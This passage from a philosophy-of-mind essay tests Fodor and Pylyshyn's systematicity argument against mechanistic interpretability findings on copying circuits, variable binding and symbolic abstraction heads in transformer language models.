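| Vocabulary of 50 tokens | 0% |
| Vocabulary of 100 tokens, two rules | 5% |
| Vocabulary of 100 tokens, ten rules | 95% |
| Vocabulary of 500 tokens or more | close to 100% |
| All tokens free to take either role | 98% |
| Every token restricted to one role | near 0% |

The models with 100 tokens and two rules are especially interesting because they gave the right answers on new prompts with a flip rate of only 5 per cent. They had the ability before they had the common cause that Li and Webb were looking for. After much longer training, the flip rate rose sharply. (A low flip rate doesn't prove that a model has a list. Its tokens might share a cause that acts at another position, or one that adding a vector can't switch.)

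The results hardly depended on the architecture. Transformers in which the same matrix produced queries, keys and values reached a flip rate of 100 per cent, and so did a plain network without attention, in all five runs. The evidence from the plain network is weaker in that it doesn't show where the common cause is. The network has no separate running vector for each position, so Li and Webb had to add the difference to its whole hidden state.

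These results support both sides. Fodor and McLaughlin were right that a network's architecture doesn't determine whether it will be systematic, since the same transformer's flip rate ranged from 0 to 100 per cent. But very different networks became systematic when the data were varied enough. A connectionist can therefore propose the law that a network trained on sufficiently varied examples will treat new combinations as it treats familiar ones. People encounter almost every name they learn as both a subject and an object, so their experience would meet this condition. Whether evolution has already supplied some of people's systematicity is a separate question.

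### No constituents and no meaning

A third classicist response is that copying is too narrow to matter. In Fodor and Pylyshyn's example, a machine derives P from "P and Q", where P is part of a larger expression and both have truth conditions. The copying circuit moves a token from one place to another. It seems to have no meanings and no constituent structure to respond to.

Fodor and Pylyshyn use a broad standard for meaning. They count representations of symbols as representations of the world, and give as an example the concept WORD, which represents words. By that standard, a state that represents the presence of the token "cat" would qualify as meaningful, even if it represents nothing about cats.

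On structure, the circuit does better than it first appears. In the ten-token example, the running vector at the second position of "cat sat" has a 1 in the current slot for "sat" and a 1 in the previous slot for "cat". For "sat cat", the two tokens exchange places:

| Text | Current slots at the second position | Previous slots at the second position |
|---|---|---|
| cat sat | sat | cat |
| sat cat | cat | sat |

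The two records contain the same tokens in different arrangements, as aRb and bRa do. The difference in arrangement depends on the previous-token head, which moves "cat" to a different group of slots. If the head instead added the embedding of "cat" unchanged to the embedding of "sat", the sum would be the same for both texts, and the circuit's output couldn't depend on which token came first.

Under Fodor and McLaughlin's stricter standard for constituents, a real part must be present whenever the whole is, so that it can have effects of its own. The mark for "cat" meets this standard. It is present whenever the record of "sat after cat" is, and a researcher can replace it with a mark for "dog", which changes what the position matches but not what the head copies from that position.

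The classicist is still right that this structure is shallow. In "P and Q", P can itself be "R and S", and so on without limit. The record of "sat after cat" can't take the place of "cat" in a further record, at least not in a two-layer circuit, because the previous-token head acts only once. The circuit also doesn't derive one truth from another. It is a counterexample to the claim that trained networks have no structured states and no processes that respond to structure, but it is not a model of human thought. To show more than that, a connectionist needs evidence about other rules.

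### A rule in one part of the system

Real models copy imperfectly, and a classicist could take the imperfections to show that the rule only roughly describes the network. Andy Clark's *Connectionism, competence, and explanation* offers an alternative in its "rogue" model, where only one part or aspect of a system embodies a competence theory. Such a theory describes the solution to a class of problems without specifying the algorithm that carries it out.

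A transformer that has memorised which words go together and also has a copying circuit looks like a rogue. In the text "start red cat seven on cat", the circuit raises the score of "seven" by 9.67. Suppose the memorised statistics raise the score of "sat".

| Added to the score of "sat" | Probability of "seven" | Probability of "sat" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | more than 99.9% | less than 0.1% |
| 5 | 99.0% | 0.9% |
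| 12 | 8.9% | 91.1% |

In the last row, the model breaks the copying rule even though the circuit does the same thing as in the first row. The model will also complete "cat sat ... cat" more easily than "sat cat ... sat", because word statistics help only with the former. Unequal performance on a pair and its reverse is therefore poor evidence against a common cause. Testing for one requires separating the circuit's contribution from that of word statistics, for instance by disabling the induction head and checking whether the preference for "sat" remains.

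In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) observed something like a rogue model as it developed. They trained a transformer of 37.8 million parameters on short computer programs. Each program has 16 lines that give a value to a letter, such as "k = 2", "j = k" and "w = j", and a final line that names the letter whose value the model must find. If that letter is w, the model has to follow the chain from w to j, j to k and k to 2, and ignore lines that lead elsewhere. The chains were one to four steps long. They generated 500,000 programs and used 450,000 for training.

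The model first learned only that the answer is a number, and was right about 12 per cent of the time. Its accuracy then jumped to 56 per cent as it learned to pick the number in the first line, or sometimes the second. This was often right because longer chains tend to begin early in the program. Much later it learned to follow chains, and its accuracy rose above 99.9 per cent.

The model kept using the shortcut after it learned the general method. Wu and colleagues used interchange interventions to trace how the number reached the end of the program. When the answer was in the first line, the model generally still sent it straight to the end in an early layer, as it had done before it could follow chains. It used the general method mainly when the shortcut would have failed.

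By Davies's definition, the rule "follow the chain" then covers fewer cases than the model's accuracy suggests, because many of the right answers for programs with the number in the first line have a different cause. An accuracy test would count those answers as evidence for the rule, but they aren't, just as a correct "sat" after "cat sat ... cat" isn't evidence of copying if it comes from word statistics that happen to favour "sat".

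### Rules richer than copying

The general method in Wu and colleagues' model is a richer rule than copying because each step supplies what the next one looks up. Some of its steps share a cause. One attention head in layer 8 took part in both the second and third steps of a chain, while the first step relied mainly on two other heads. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) tests a transformer that runs the same layers several times, which makes more sharing possible. Each question requires two facts, and the answer to the first is the subject of the second. Interventions suggested that the first pass through the layers finds the intermediate answer, and that later passes can reuse the same rule for the second fact.

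Wu and colleagues also found separate subspaces for numbers and for letters. When they exchanged only the contents of one subspace between two programs, the model's answer changed as it should in 92.17 per cent of cases for numbers and 87.08 per cent for letters. This rules out a list with an entry for each combination of letter and number, but it doesn't show that the rule is general. The programs used ten digits and 26 letters, and the two subspaces had ten and 26 dimensions, enough for each digit and letter to have its own direction. The model could therefore have a separate rule for each letter, like the token rules for copying. Wu and colleagues didn't withhold any letter from training to test this.

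Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used a far larger set of tokens. They gave language models two examples of the pattern ABA or ABB, made of random tokens, and the beginning of a third. Llama-3.1 70B was right 95 per cent of the time. They found three kinds of attention head behind its answers:

1. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads mark a token according to whether it matches the first or the second token in its example. The mark stands for "A" or "B", whichever tokens fill those roles.
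2. In middle layers, symbolic induction heads work out which role comes next from the roles in the earlier examples.
3. In late layers, retrieval heads find the token that fills this role in the new example and predict it.

To test whether the first two kinds of head carry roles rather than tokens, Yang and colleagues compared prompts such as "cat sat cat" and "sat cat cat". Both end in "cat", which has the A role in one and the B role in the other. Moving a head's output from one prompt to the other pushed the model towards the answer for the other role. Disabling the heads with the largest effects quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero. When they disabled comparison heads instead, they had to disable almost all the heads in the model to get the same result.

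The heads' outputs also retained some information about the particular tokens, so they weren't purely abstract. But a decoder that learned to tell ABA from ABB with one set of tokens was right more than 98 per cent of the time with completely different tokens. Part of each output is therefore the same for all tokens, which is what a general rule needs. The decoder alone would show only that the information is there, but together with the interventions it makes a good case for a common cause. (Yang and colleagues point out that people's reasoning also depends on its content, so some leftover token information need not separate the models from us.)

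This mechanism is distinct from the copying circuit. Across the attention heads of Llama-3.1 70B, the score for symbolic induction was almost unrelated to the prefix-matching score for ordinary induction heads, with a correlation of 0.11. GPT-2 also has induction heads, but its four versions did poorly on the task and showed no robust sign of symbol abstraction heads. The other nine of the 13 models did well and had all three kinds of head. A model can evidently have tacit knowledge of the copying rule without tacit knowledge of the rule for ABA. Li and Webb's small transformers developed only the first kind of head and applied the rule to the new example in another way, so the same behaviour can again have different causes.

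Yang and colleagues think their results support the old claim that abstract thought needs symbols of some kind, for which they cite Fodor and Pylyshyn. The results support that claim more within each task than across tasks. The same three stages appeared in analogies between strings of letters and in analogies between words, such as pairs of opposites. The heads that mattered for letter strings were often the ones that mattered for ABA and ABB, but for word analogies the correlations were low or even negative. The model seems to have several mechanisms with the same design, and the mirror constraint requires a common cause, which a shared design doesn't provide. For example, two copies of Syst could read aloud by the same method, but correcting one wouldn't change the other.

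Even within a task, an internal state may cause the model's behaviour only when the problem is presented in one format. The symbolic induction heads largely coincide with the heads that produce function vectors (a correlation of 0.86). *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) cites evidence that moving a function vector can change a model's behaviour but not work the same way when the input format changes. It therefore treats whether the vector changes behaviour and whether its effect stays constant across inputs as separate findings. Davies's criterion requires both, because a state that switches the rule only for examples in one layout is a common factor only for that layout.

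Models can have such a mechanism before they reliably give the right answers. Wessel, in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, tracked the three stages in three families of models as the number of examples in the prompt grew. With one example, accuracy was 17 per cent, but inserting activations from a run with a different number of examples raised it to 88 per cent. The later stages must already have been able to use the rule, so the low accuracy came from a weak signal about which rule applied. Someone judging by outputs alone would have concluded that the model didn't have the rule.

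The copying circuit does contribute to some richer tasks. *Assign and Add* (2026) notes that models often use an induction circuit to connect a variable with its value, and studies how transformers learn to combine this with arithmetic. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) tests three models on texts of the form "Ann lives in Paris. Ben lives in Rome. Ann lives in". The best model, OLMoE, named the right city 91 per cent of the time. Disabling its previous-token heads lowered its accuracy by 37.6 percentage points. Disabling five heads chosen because they attended to the right city, after excluding heads that mostly attend to the start of the text, lowered it by only 0.8 points. In this task, as in copying, a head's attention pattern is a poor guide to whether it causes the answer.

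Training can also determine whether a model matches items by content or by position. *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) compares models trained only on text with models trained on text and images, using questions about lists of up to eight objects. Interchange interventions indicated that the text-only models mainly used position, such as "the third item", while a model also trained on images matched the content of the items. A method based on position tends to fail on lists longer than those in training. On shorter lists both kinds of model can give the same answers, but only the model that matches content has a mechanism that would work for an item wherever it appeared.
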